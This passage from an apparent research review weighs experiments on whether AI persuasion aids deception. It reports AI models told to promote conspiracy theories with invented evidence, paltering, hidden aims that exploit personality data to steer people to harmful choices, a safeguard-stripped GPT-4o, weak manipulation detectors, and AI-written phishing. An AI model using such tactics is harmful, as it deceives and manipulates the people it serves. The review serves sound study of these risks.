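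She might not realise it, either. The counsellors who practised without feedback became more confident in their listening and questioning, by 0.36 points on an eight-point scale, while their empathy got worse. Those who had feedback improved at asking questions and reflecting, but their confidence in these skills didn't rise significantly. Self-confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether coaching works. *AI as a debate coach* (Huang, 2026) studied students' confidence and their opinions of AI-assisted debating, and even a large rise in confidence wouldn't show that the students had become more persuasive.

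Louie and colleagues had no group that trained without AI, so they can't say whether AI coaching beats an ordinary lesson. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) makes that comparison. Personal feedback from an AI coach raised people's scores for empathic communication by 0.98 standard deviations, a video lesson raised them by 0.55, and the two together raised them by 1.26. These scores again measure how people communicate, and a persuader who shows more empathy may or may not change more minds. In the debaters' first two experiments, human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

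### Coaching for a misleading cause

No participant in these studies was asked to use what they had learnt to mislead someone, so we can't estimate differential uplift from them. The skills could serve both honest and dishonest persuasion. A well-organised message or a show of empathy would help a fraudster advertising a flat he doesn't own as much as it would help an honest landlord.

Some of the coaching also rewards behaviour without checking whether it is honest. AL calculates a persuasiveness score from the share of claims that have a supporting premise, and an invented statistic would count as support. ACE accepts any reasoning that supports an offer. It also advises buyers to finish by praising the seller's negotiating skill or listing their own concessions, and not to reveal that they got the better deal. Insincere praise is manipulation on the trickery account, though it is mild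 compared with fraud.

Bargaining also gives people a reason to lie about their limits. In a sample conversation from Shea and colleagues, a buyer with a budget of $13,500 tells the chatbot that $13,100 is the most he can pay, then offers $13,300 and finally $13,500. The list of mistakes doesn't include false statements, so a buyer could bluff more after coaching, get a better price and count as a success. Counting how many buyers in the transcripts lied about their budget, with and without coaching, would be a first step towards measuring differential uplift.

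## Does AI persuasion work as well for false claims as for true ones?

When people are unsure what to believe, AI can argue for a false claim about as persuasively as for a true one. True claims are more persuasive when people already know the right answer, or when they later find out that the AI misled them.

These results are the closest evidence on whether persuasive skill carries over to deception, though none of the studies compares honest and dishonest people with and without AI help. Researchers varied whether the AI argued for something true or false, and two studies also compared it with human persuaders who did the same. Those two studies can be used to estimate whether delegating persuasion to an AI helps more with false claims than with true ones. They are weaker evidence about writing help and coaching, because a person who reads an AI's lie may decide not to use it.

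A persuader can argue for a false conclusion, or use false evidence to support a political opinion that is neither true nor false. The largest experiments are about false evidence.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants, although some people took part more than once. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers used AI to check the 466,769 factual claims the models made, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

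The table shows how much each change added to the models' effect on opinion, and what happened to the share of claims rated accurate.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 | Higher, if later training was the same |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 | 2.2 points lower |
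| Extra training on 9,000 successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, not significant | 4.9 points higher |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | 12.5 points lower |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 | 10 to 16 points lower in the most persuasive models |
| Personal data about the target | 0.4 | Not compared |

The second model in the table was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies change minds. At each turn it scored at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A manipulator could therefore get a persuasive AI without depending on a company that might refuse to help. The method added only 0.6 points to the persuasiveness of large commercial models.

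Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more claims. When told to give facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight instructions Hackenburg and colleagues tried, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

They also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about sixteen accurate claims instead of five.

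Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion instructions on 60 of the same issues and counted 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 experiments. The newer model is the most likely reason, although the study didn't compare the models directly.

### Do the false claims help?

False claims might make an AI more persuasive, or an AI that has to produce many claims might run out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it was 0.7 points less persuasive than when they gave it the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. But telling the model to fabricate raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test of the effect of lying. Across all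 their conditions, among versions that made the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

If false claims work only as well as true ones, that is not very reassuring, because a persuader who runs out of true claims can continue with false ones.

The 2026 study of debaters and canvassers supports the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 conditions, each a group of human persuaders or a version of an AI. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion among the conditions (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The researchers suggest that persuasion depends on how many claims a persuader makes, whether or not they are accurate.

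However, a correlation across 13 conditions is weak evidence that making more claims causes more persuasion. Besides making more claims, the AI wrote longer messages, replied faster and may have chosen better arguments. The test with a slowed-down AI doesn't isolate the effect of claims, because the researchers cut its speed and message length together, and the number of claims fell as a result. When they included both word count and number of claims in one model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, but other differences between the conditions could still explain it.

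The gap between the correlations, 0.89 for all claims and 0.75 for accurate ones, is also uncertain. If the 13 conditions were independent draws from a larger set, the 95% intervals would be about 0.67 to 0.97 and 0.36 to 0.92, respectively. Errors in fact-checking could also produce the gap. Counting accurate claims requires a second judgement about each claim, which can add errors that weaken the correlation.

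Even if making more claims does persuade people more, we don't know why. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade the target a little more, that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that suits the target, or that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, a target could change their mind without remembering any of the facts.

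Targets were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with targets' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Targets' feeling that they had learnt a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Studies of political opinions can't show whether people resist false conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was randomly assigned an AI that argued for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

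The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |

The difference in size between the two effects was not significant in either experiment. With the unsafeguarded model, arguing for the theory had a larger effect by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0), so the experiment rules out a large average advantage for truth. The targets started near the middle of the scale, at about 55, so they had nearly as much room to move up as down. There was no control group, but earlier research had found almost no change in belief after conversations about something else.

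The standard model's safeguards rarely stopped it from arguing for the theory, which it did in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. In one of these conversations, a target's confidence in the aircraft theory rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o gave them made-up evidence.

With the unsafeguarded model, arguing against a theory produced large changes in belief more often than arguing for it, an advantage for truth that the averages don't show. Of the targets who heard arguments against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguing for a theory more often produced small increases in belief.

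In both experiments, targets also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed. But the paper reports the opposite pattern for all four experiments combined, so it is unclear which kind of AI people preferred.

#### Misleading people with true facts

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories worked about as well as before, reducing belief by 11.0 points. Arguing for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction.

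Part of the drop came from the AI not following its instructions. In 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the others, the AI raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's effect. By these figures, roughly 4 of the 7 points lost came from weaker arguments and 3 from the AI switching sides or refusing. This split is approximate, because the AI may have failed to promote the theories that were hardest to defend.

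An AI can therefore promote a false conclusion while mostly telling the truth. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The charity volunteer does the same when she mentions the £40 operation and leaves out the overheads. Under the accuracy instruction, only 6% of the AI's claims for the theories were clearly false, down from 23% without it. Even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, the standard model raised belief by 11.5 points.

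#### Newer models, corrections and posts

The fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence.

| Model | AI told to argue for the theory | AI told to argue against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

Claude's share of false claims was about half that of the other two models, yet it raised belief at least as much. These models differ in many ways, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence that extra lies add little persuasive effect. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and targets' belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points.

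Corrections worked well. After the conversations promoting a theory, the researchers told targets that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving targets 5.8 points more sceptical than at the start. But the correction was immediate and thorough, and the researchers themselves admitted the deception. Someone persuaded by a fraudster to pay a deposit usually won't get such a correction in time.

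Arguing for the truth also changed what people were willing to say in public more than arguing for a falsehood did. In the fourth experiment, targets wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After they heard arguments against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Conversations promoting the theory had much smaller effects. Claude and Grok each raised the share who would post in favour by almost 9 points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini had no clear effect.

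People may be more careful about what they post than about what they believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The asymmetry appeared even among targets whose beliefs hadn't moved towards the AI's position. This asymmetry would hinder a propagandist who needs targets to spread a story, but not a fraudster who only needs them to believe it. The study measured intentions to post, and no one posted anything.

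### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Liu and colleagues come closer to measuring differential uplift, because both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the paid human persuaders argued for right answers to some quiz questions and wrong answers to others. The people they tried to persuade earned money for answering correctly, and another group took the quiz without a persuader. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

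| Answer the persuader argued for | Quiz taken alone | Human persuader | Claude | Claude's extra effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70.2 | 78.0 | 82.4 | 4.4 |
| Wrong | 70.2 | 62.4 | 55.1 | 7.3 |

Someone who delegated the argument to Claude would have gained 4.4 points when telling the truth and 7.3 when misleading. Differential uplift is therefore 2.9 points, with an interval of roughly −2.7 to 8.5 if we treat the groups as independent. The paper also reports how often targets chose the answer their persuader wanted. By that measure, Claude led by 3.5 points for right answers and 10.3 for wrong ones, a differential uplift of 6.8 points. The two measures ought to agree more closely, so the size of the differential uplift is uncertain.

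The difference may also arise because the quiz was fairly easy. Targets who already get 70% of the answers right can improve by at most 30 percentage points, but they can get worse by 70. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The result even reverses when Claude's contribution is measured as a share of the answers that human persuaders failed to win. When humans argued for right answers, targets still got 22.0% wrong, and Claude's extra 4.4 points would have corrected a fifth of these. When humans argued for wrong answers, targets still got 62.4% right, and Claude's extra 7.3 points would have made about an eighth of these wrong. By this measure, delegating to Claude helped truthful persuaders more.

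A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, had the same difficulty. DeepSeek persuaded people of wrong answers more often than humans had (34.7% compared with 28.2%), but it was not clearly better at persuading them of right answers. Humans had succeeded with about 90% of the right answers, which left DeepSeek little room to do better. The human figures also came from the earlier experiment, so the comparison wasn't randomised.

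### Advice that is repeatedly wrong

A liar may lose the trust of a target they deal with repeatedly. In the quiz, Claude's success at persuading targets of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success with right answers hardly changed. Targets who had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, instead of 72.6%. Resisting a human persuader had no such effect.

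Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Targets answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one or, in some experiments, did each half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the target. Some targets were told the correct answer after every discussion, and others were never told.

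The table shows how often the AI changed the target's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Target's view before the fifth conversation | Told the correct answers? | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. The 10-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. With feedback, targets became warier, but in 61% of cases, those who were unsure still adopted the answer of an AI they had seen get four answers wrong.

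Targets without feedback sometimes rejected false claims in the earlier conversations, but didn't then distrust the AI that had made those claims. When targets found out that an AI had been wrong, they couldn't tell whether it had made honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

These percentages are higher than we should expect elsewhere, partly because the AI always disagreed in the fifth conversation and so had more room to change people's minds. The targets in these experiments were American students, and they weren't paid for correct answers. Comparing the results with and without feedback is more informative than the exact rates.

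Feedback is also much more common in some situations than in others. If a tenant's AI agent invents a safety rule about boilers, the landlord can look it up and ignore the agent's next email. But a fraudster who advertises a flat he doesn't own needs to be believed only once, because he has the deposit by the time the target finds out.

### When truth has an advantage

Arguing for the truth gave the AI little advantage in these conversations unless the target was already confident. Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which the AI's past record couldn't explain the result. For targets who had been 50% confident in their answer, the AI was only about 1 percentage point more likely to succeed when arguing for the truth. At 90% confidence, its advantage was about 17 points. Confidence made people with the right answer much harder to persuade, but had less effect on people with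 the wrong answer.

This may be why Costello and colleagues found that truth had no advantage on average among people who had chosen theories they were unsure about. It also makes the result less reassuring, since people tend to ask for advice when they aren't confident. Confidence isn't a reliable sign of knowledge either. Of the answers targets gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

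The advantage of true answers also depended on conversation. When the AI only stated an answer, without giving reasons, people were no more likely to accept it if it was true. Discussion gives people a chance to find a contradiction, and some false answers are hard to defend. In one question, people had to work out when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Overall, though, the models rarely conceded. The researchers later used GPT-5 without the two questions that had caused the most concessions, and it didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations.

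The last experiment by Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human persuaders, so it also provides data for all four cells. The table shows how often each changed the target's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Claim | Human persuader | GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 65% | 78% | 13 points |
| False | 33% | 63% | 30 points |

Differential uplift from delegation is 17 points in this experiment. With only 263 conversations, the interval runs from about −5 to 40, so the experiment can't establish that AI helps more with false claims. Unlike in the quiz, however, the estimated uplift is still larger for false claims when we count only the targets whom a human would have failed to persuade. GPT-5 would have persuaded about 37% of them when arguing for a true claim and 45% when arguing for a false one.

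People may gain more from AI when they mislead because they are bad at arguing for things they don't believe. Human persuaders had answered the same questions before the researchers assigned them a side. When they had to argue against their own answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned claim was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the gap was much smaller, at 56% for true claims and 43% for false ones. Someone who knows that a claim is false may struggle to invent reasons for it, or may feel uncomfortable pressing it on another person. GPT-5 can supply the reasons, and the person's discomfort doesn't show in the text it writes.

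## Do manipulative tactics make AI influence stronger?

In studies, telling an AI to use tactics such as guilt, fear and flattery has usually added little to its influence. The clearest exception is advice about health supplements, where an AI told to use such tactics changed noticeably more minds than one without those instructions. The AI did the persuading in all of these studies, so the results mainly apply to people who delegate persuasion to an AI.

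The best test compares two AIs with the same aim, only one of which has instructions to manipulate. If both influence people about equally, a dishonest user could still get most of that influence from a tool that refuses to write guilt trips. Comparing a manipulative AI with a neutral one can't show whether manipulation adds anything, because an AI that argues for something will probably move people more than one that doesn't, whatever tactics it uses.

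### The same aim with and without tactics

Akbulut and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind ran the largest test of this kind. Their nine studies involved 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Some participants considered a policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one that didn't.

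All participants first gave their preference on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read six one-sided information cards, and the rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden aim in every conversation, but only half of those who talked with it got a version instructed to use manipulative tactics.

People who were neutral or already leaned the AI's way counted as influenced if they moved at least half the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. People who leaned the other way had to cross the midpoint. The table combines the paper's counts for both groups.

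| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden aim | AI with a hidden aim and tactics | Added by tactics, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 40% | 51% | 53% | 2 (−2 to 6) |
| Finance | 25% | 51% | 56% | 5 (1 to 9) |
| Health | 52% | 46% | 57% | 11 (7 to 15) |

On policy and finance, the AI that wasn't told to use manipulative tactics beat the cards by more than four-fifths as much as the AI that was. Someone who had it make a dishonest investment pitch would have lost little influence by leaving out those instructions.

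In the health studies, the AI without tactic instructions did worse than the cards. Participants also rated it less knowledgeable than the AI with the instructions (2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3) and less helpful (2.7 compared with 3.2). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick to the information it had been given, making the conversation dull. If the tactic instructions made Gemini less cautious, some of the 11 points may have come from a livelier conversation and not from guilt or fear.

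The two versions of the AI may also have differed in honesty, because the researchers mention an instruction not to deceive for the version without tactics but not for the other. Some of the effect listed under tactics in the table could therefore come from false claims, although earlier experiments found that false claims add little persuasive effect when an AI can already make plenty of true ones.

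Participants could also act on their views by signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser, or putting part of a bonus towards a campaign, their chosen funds or a supplement. Tactics made no significant difference to any of the six actions measured. In the finance studies, for example, 62.3% of people invested some of their bonus after talking to the AI with tactics, 59.9% after talking to the one without, and 52.1% after reading the cards.

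A small effect is still plausible. The researchers measured two kinds of belief change and two kinds of action in each of the three subject areas, and all 12 results were at least slightly higher for the AI with tactics. Only three differences were statistically significant, one in finance and two in health. Several results came from the same people, so they are weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be, but they make an effect of exactly zero less likely.

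Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, they were more likely to sign up or pay for something but less likely to strengthen their existing beliefs. These comparisons don't show that manipulation in particular works better in one country than another, because they pooled people who had talked to the AI with people who had read cards, and because the policies differed by country.

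### Frequent tactics and successful ones

The instructions did change how the AI argued. Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the AI had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden aim. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and blaming or belittling another group.

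A model may produce some of these cues just because it has something to argue for. In simulated conversations, where a second AI played the participant, cues appeared in 1.9% of the model's replies when it was only helping with a decision, 22.3% when it had a hidden aim, and 64.5% when it was also told to manipulate.

On policy, then, more than three times as many cues went with only about 2 points more influence. The gap between the two groups was smaller than those percentages suggest, however, because one person reads several replies. If each reply has an independent probability *p* of containing a cue, the chance of meeting at least one in *n* replies is

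1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Over five replies, that comes to about 84% with the instructions and 37% without them. The true figures are probably lower, since cues are likely to cluster in certain conversations. Even so, many people in the group without instructions must have encountered some manipulation. The experiment shows what happens when nobody asks for manipulative tactics, and removing every cue might reduce influence further.

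Researchers therefore need to measure how often a model manipulates separately from how well its manipulation works. A model could use guilt constantly and only annoy people, or use a very effective tactic so rarely that a count of attempts would make it look safe. Failed attempts also matter if manipulation is itself a harm.

People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the AI belittled a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No manipulative cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

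These correlations don't show which tactics work. An AI might appeal to guilt only when someone is resisting, so these appeals would be correlated with failure even if they helped a little. To measure their effect, researchers would have to add them to some conversations at random and keep the rest of the argument the same.

Errors in spotting the cues could also hide real links. The model that counted them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on a set chosen to be difficult. It counted cues only in the policy conversations, so the number in the health conversations, where the instructions made the most difference, is unknown.

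### Steering people towards a bad choice

A smaller experiment found no benefit from a list of tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make three imaginary decisions each. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and criticism at work.

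Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For a fitness tracker, for instance, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one over the person's budget, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help. The second had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others and none for the good one. The third had the same scoring system and a list of 11 tactics, such as flattery, guilt trips and false urgency.

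The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option, including from one harmful option to another.

| Decision | Neutral AI | AI with a hidden aim | AI with a hidden aim and listed tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The listed tactics made no detectable difference, but each group had only 37 to 41 people, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one in DeepMind's health studies. For purchases, the difference was 1.8 points, with an interval from about 15 points in favour of the simpler AI to 11 points in favour of the one with tactics. This interval treats each person's three decisions as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is greater.

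The AI with only a hidden aim was also manipulative. Both manipulative versions had the results of the participant's personality test and were told to consider that person's emotions and vulnerabilities before replying. Sabour and colleagues therefore tested whether a list of tactics helps an AI that is already looking for weaknesses to exploit.

The AI with the list also made little use of some of the best-known tactics. In conversations about purchases, it most often emphasized how good a choice would feel (30% of replies) or drew attention away from drawbacks (23%). Guilt trips made up 2.4% of replies in the purchase conversations and 5.1% in the emotional ones. Claims to superior knowledge made up less than 0.5% in both. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence on the effects of guilt or false authority.

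The tactics might even have made the AI's hidden motive easier to notice. When participants gave their general impressions of the conversations about purchases, 28.9% of those who had faced the listed tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% of those who had faced the simpler manipulative AI and none in the neutral group. The difference between the two manipulative versions could be due to chance. If it is real, a fraudster who wants a second payment from the same target might do better without the tactics.

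Sabour and colleagues found that an AI that argued for a bad option moved more people towards it than one that tried to help. They conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm, but no version of the AI admitted which option it favoured, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from hiding the aim. People might also have been more careful if they had been spending their own money.

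### Detecting manipulation and predicting its effect

If manipulative tactics contribute little, software that detects them should be poor at identifying the conversations that change people's minds. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with a dataset called PUPPET. In the study, 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps work. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

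Two of the six groups talked to a neutral AI. In the other four, the AI had a hidden incentive, which was harmful in two groups (for example, making the user dependent on it) and benevolent in the other two. At every turn, a program offered these AIs three tactics picked at random, and they could use one or none. People whose AI had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Because every AI with a hidden incentive also had tactics available, the study can't separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of the tactics.

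Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score all the conversations using instructions that other researchers had written for detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. Each conversation received nine scores, eight of which had almost no correlation with how far the person's belief had moved (between −0.05 and 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). The ninth score rated how persuasive the AI was overall, not whether it was manipulative. It had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

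A company that used these detectors to find the conversations with the largest effects would mostly pick the wrong ones. But the result is only weak evidence that the tactics don't work. The measure of belief change ignored direction, so a person who recoiled from a guilt trip counted the same as one who gave in to it. Tactics are also hard to label, and labeling errors weaken any correlation. Two trained people who read the same replies agreed on which tactic the AI had used only 55% of the time.

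Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the person's final rating directly. Given the conversation and the initial rating, four models made predictions that correlated with the actual change at 0.38 to 0.46. Some of this success may come from the initial rating alone, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. The predictions were also not very useful in practice. GPT-4o, the best of the four, was off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for predicting that nobody would change their mind.

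### Authority, urgency and the crowd

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (October 2026) tried to test manipulative tactics separately in *When LLMs Manipulate*, a study of 120 people. Each participant completed 12 tasks with AI responses that appealed to expert authority, emotion and urgency, popular opinion or the common good, or that used neutral wording. Authority scored highest on the researchers' index of vulnerability, at 0.58 out of 1, followed by emotion (0.53), popular opinion (0.49) and the common good (0.46). Neutral wording scored 0.22.

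The index is a poor measure of influence because it combines how often people followed the AI's suggestion with how emotional they became and how their trust in AI changed. A frightening message could score highly by upsetting people who then ignored it. As defined in the paper, the index also rises when people lose trust, even though they might lose trust because they saw through the message. Asif and colleagues don't report how often people followed the suggestions under each kind of wording, which would have been much easier to interpret.

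Some of the statistics are also inconsistent. The paper gives a partial η² of 0.41, a measure of how much of the variation in scores the type of wording accounts for. It can be calculated from the test result, *F*, and its two degrees of freedom:

η<sub>p</sub>² = (*F* × *df*<sub>1</sub>) / (*F* × *df*<sub>1</sub> + *df*<sub>2</sub>) = (28.41 × 4) / (28.41 × 4 + 476) ≈ 0.19.

That is less than half the reported figure. The paper also gives the correlation between manipulation strength and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. Given these problems and the small number of participants, the study is a reason to test appeals to authority properly, but not to believe that they work better than guilt or urgency.

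The effect of tactics like these may also depend on who uses them. Most people probably care little about a chatbot's disapproval, but the charity volunteer's neighbour has to keep living on the same street as her. A guilt trip that fails when an AI delivers it might work when the AI drafts it and the volunteer sends it under her own name. If so, a writing tool that refused to produce guilt trips would hinder a manipulative user more than these experiments suggest. Researchers could test this by giving some people a tool that refuses such requests and others one that doesn't, then measuring how well each group persuades people they know.

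## Does AI help people who set out to deceive others?

AI helps deceivers mainly by making deception cheaper and by letting beginners do work that used to take skill. It is less clear that AI makes a skilled deceiver's individual attempts more likely to succeed. In the largest experiment comparing AI with a human expert at writing scam emails, the expert's emails did much better than the AI's when both were tailored to the recipients.

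### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have directly measured whether AI helps people manipulate others more than it helps them persuade honestly. Such an experiment would give some persuaders AI help and others none, for both honest and manipulative aims. The studies of propaganda and fraud below are indirect evidence because they cover only deceptive aims. They can suggest whether AI helps deceivers, but not whether it helps them more than it helps honest people. Most also compare an AI with a person, rather than similar people with and without AI.

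Records of real crimes can't show whether AI helps fraudsters, because fraudsters hide what they do. Mai (2026), of the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that incident reports rarely specify which AI models criminals used.

Randomised trials can test whether AI helps people commit other crimes. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking exercises and let half the people use AI. Most of the estimated gains in completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills. A similar trial of deception could have people write deceptive messages to consenting readers.

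The closest existing trial, in *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025), gave 30 inexperienced students a partly technical exercise in phishing, which means posing as a trusted sender to get people to click a link or reveal a password. All 15 students with AI finished, compared with 3 of the 15 who had the internet but no AI. The trial measured whether students could complete the exercise, and nobody received their emails, so it doesn't show that AI made them better at fooling people.

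### Propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that compared articles from covert Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns with articles that GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote to make the same claims. Among Americans who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

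GPT-3's text was more persuasive when a person edited its instructions or selected from its output, and in some conditions it was then as persuasive as the original propaganda. This is close to AI writing help, and it suggests that GPT-3 would have saved a professional propagandist time but added little or no persuasiveness. Current models are far more capable, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

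*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russian-backed website. After the site adopted AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

We would expect more output with the same persuasiveness if AI mainly makes each attempt easier. But the study compares one site before and after it adopted AI, so extra money or staff could also explain some of the growth in output. Publishing more articles also doesn't guarantee more readers.

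### Phishing by experts and by AI

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) tested spear phishing, in which the sender tailors an email to one recipient. The researchers sent four kinds of email to 101 volunteers.

| Email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Existing scam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with a person's help | 56% |

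An amateur who would otherwise have copied an old scam email would raise their success rate from 12% to 54% by having AI write the email instead. An expert would gain nothing by delegating the writing to AI, but would gain 2 percentage points by working with it.

The amateur's 42-point gain also includes the effect of tailoring. The old scam emails came from online databases and weren't written for these recipients, so an amateur who researched each person might have achieved part of it without AI.

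AI and the experts tied, but the study was too small to rule out that AI was much better or much worse. If the researchers split the volunteers evenly, each group had about 25 people, and the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 28 points either way.

In an earlier experiment with 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), GPT-4's emails had much lower click rates (30% to 44%) than emails people wrote using a set of expert rules (69% to 79%). Emails written with both GPT-4 and the rules had click rates of 43% to 81%, a range too wide to show whether AI helped people who already had the rules. AI may have caught up with experts between the two experiments, but the recipients and emails were also different.

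AI did better when compared with less experienced humans. In a Brigham Young University study described in the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026), GPT-4's scam messages fooled 28% of people and messages by cybersecurity students fooled 21%. Recipients rated how convincing the messages were, which is weaker evidence than how people act when a scam arrives unexpectedly.

### Separating AI from personalisation

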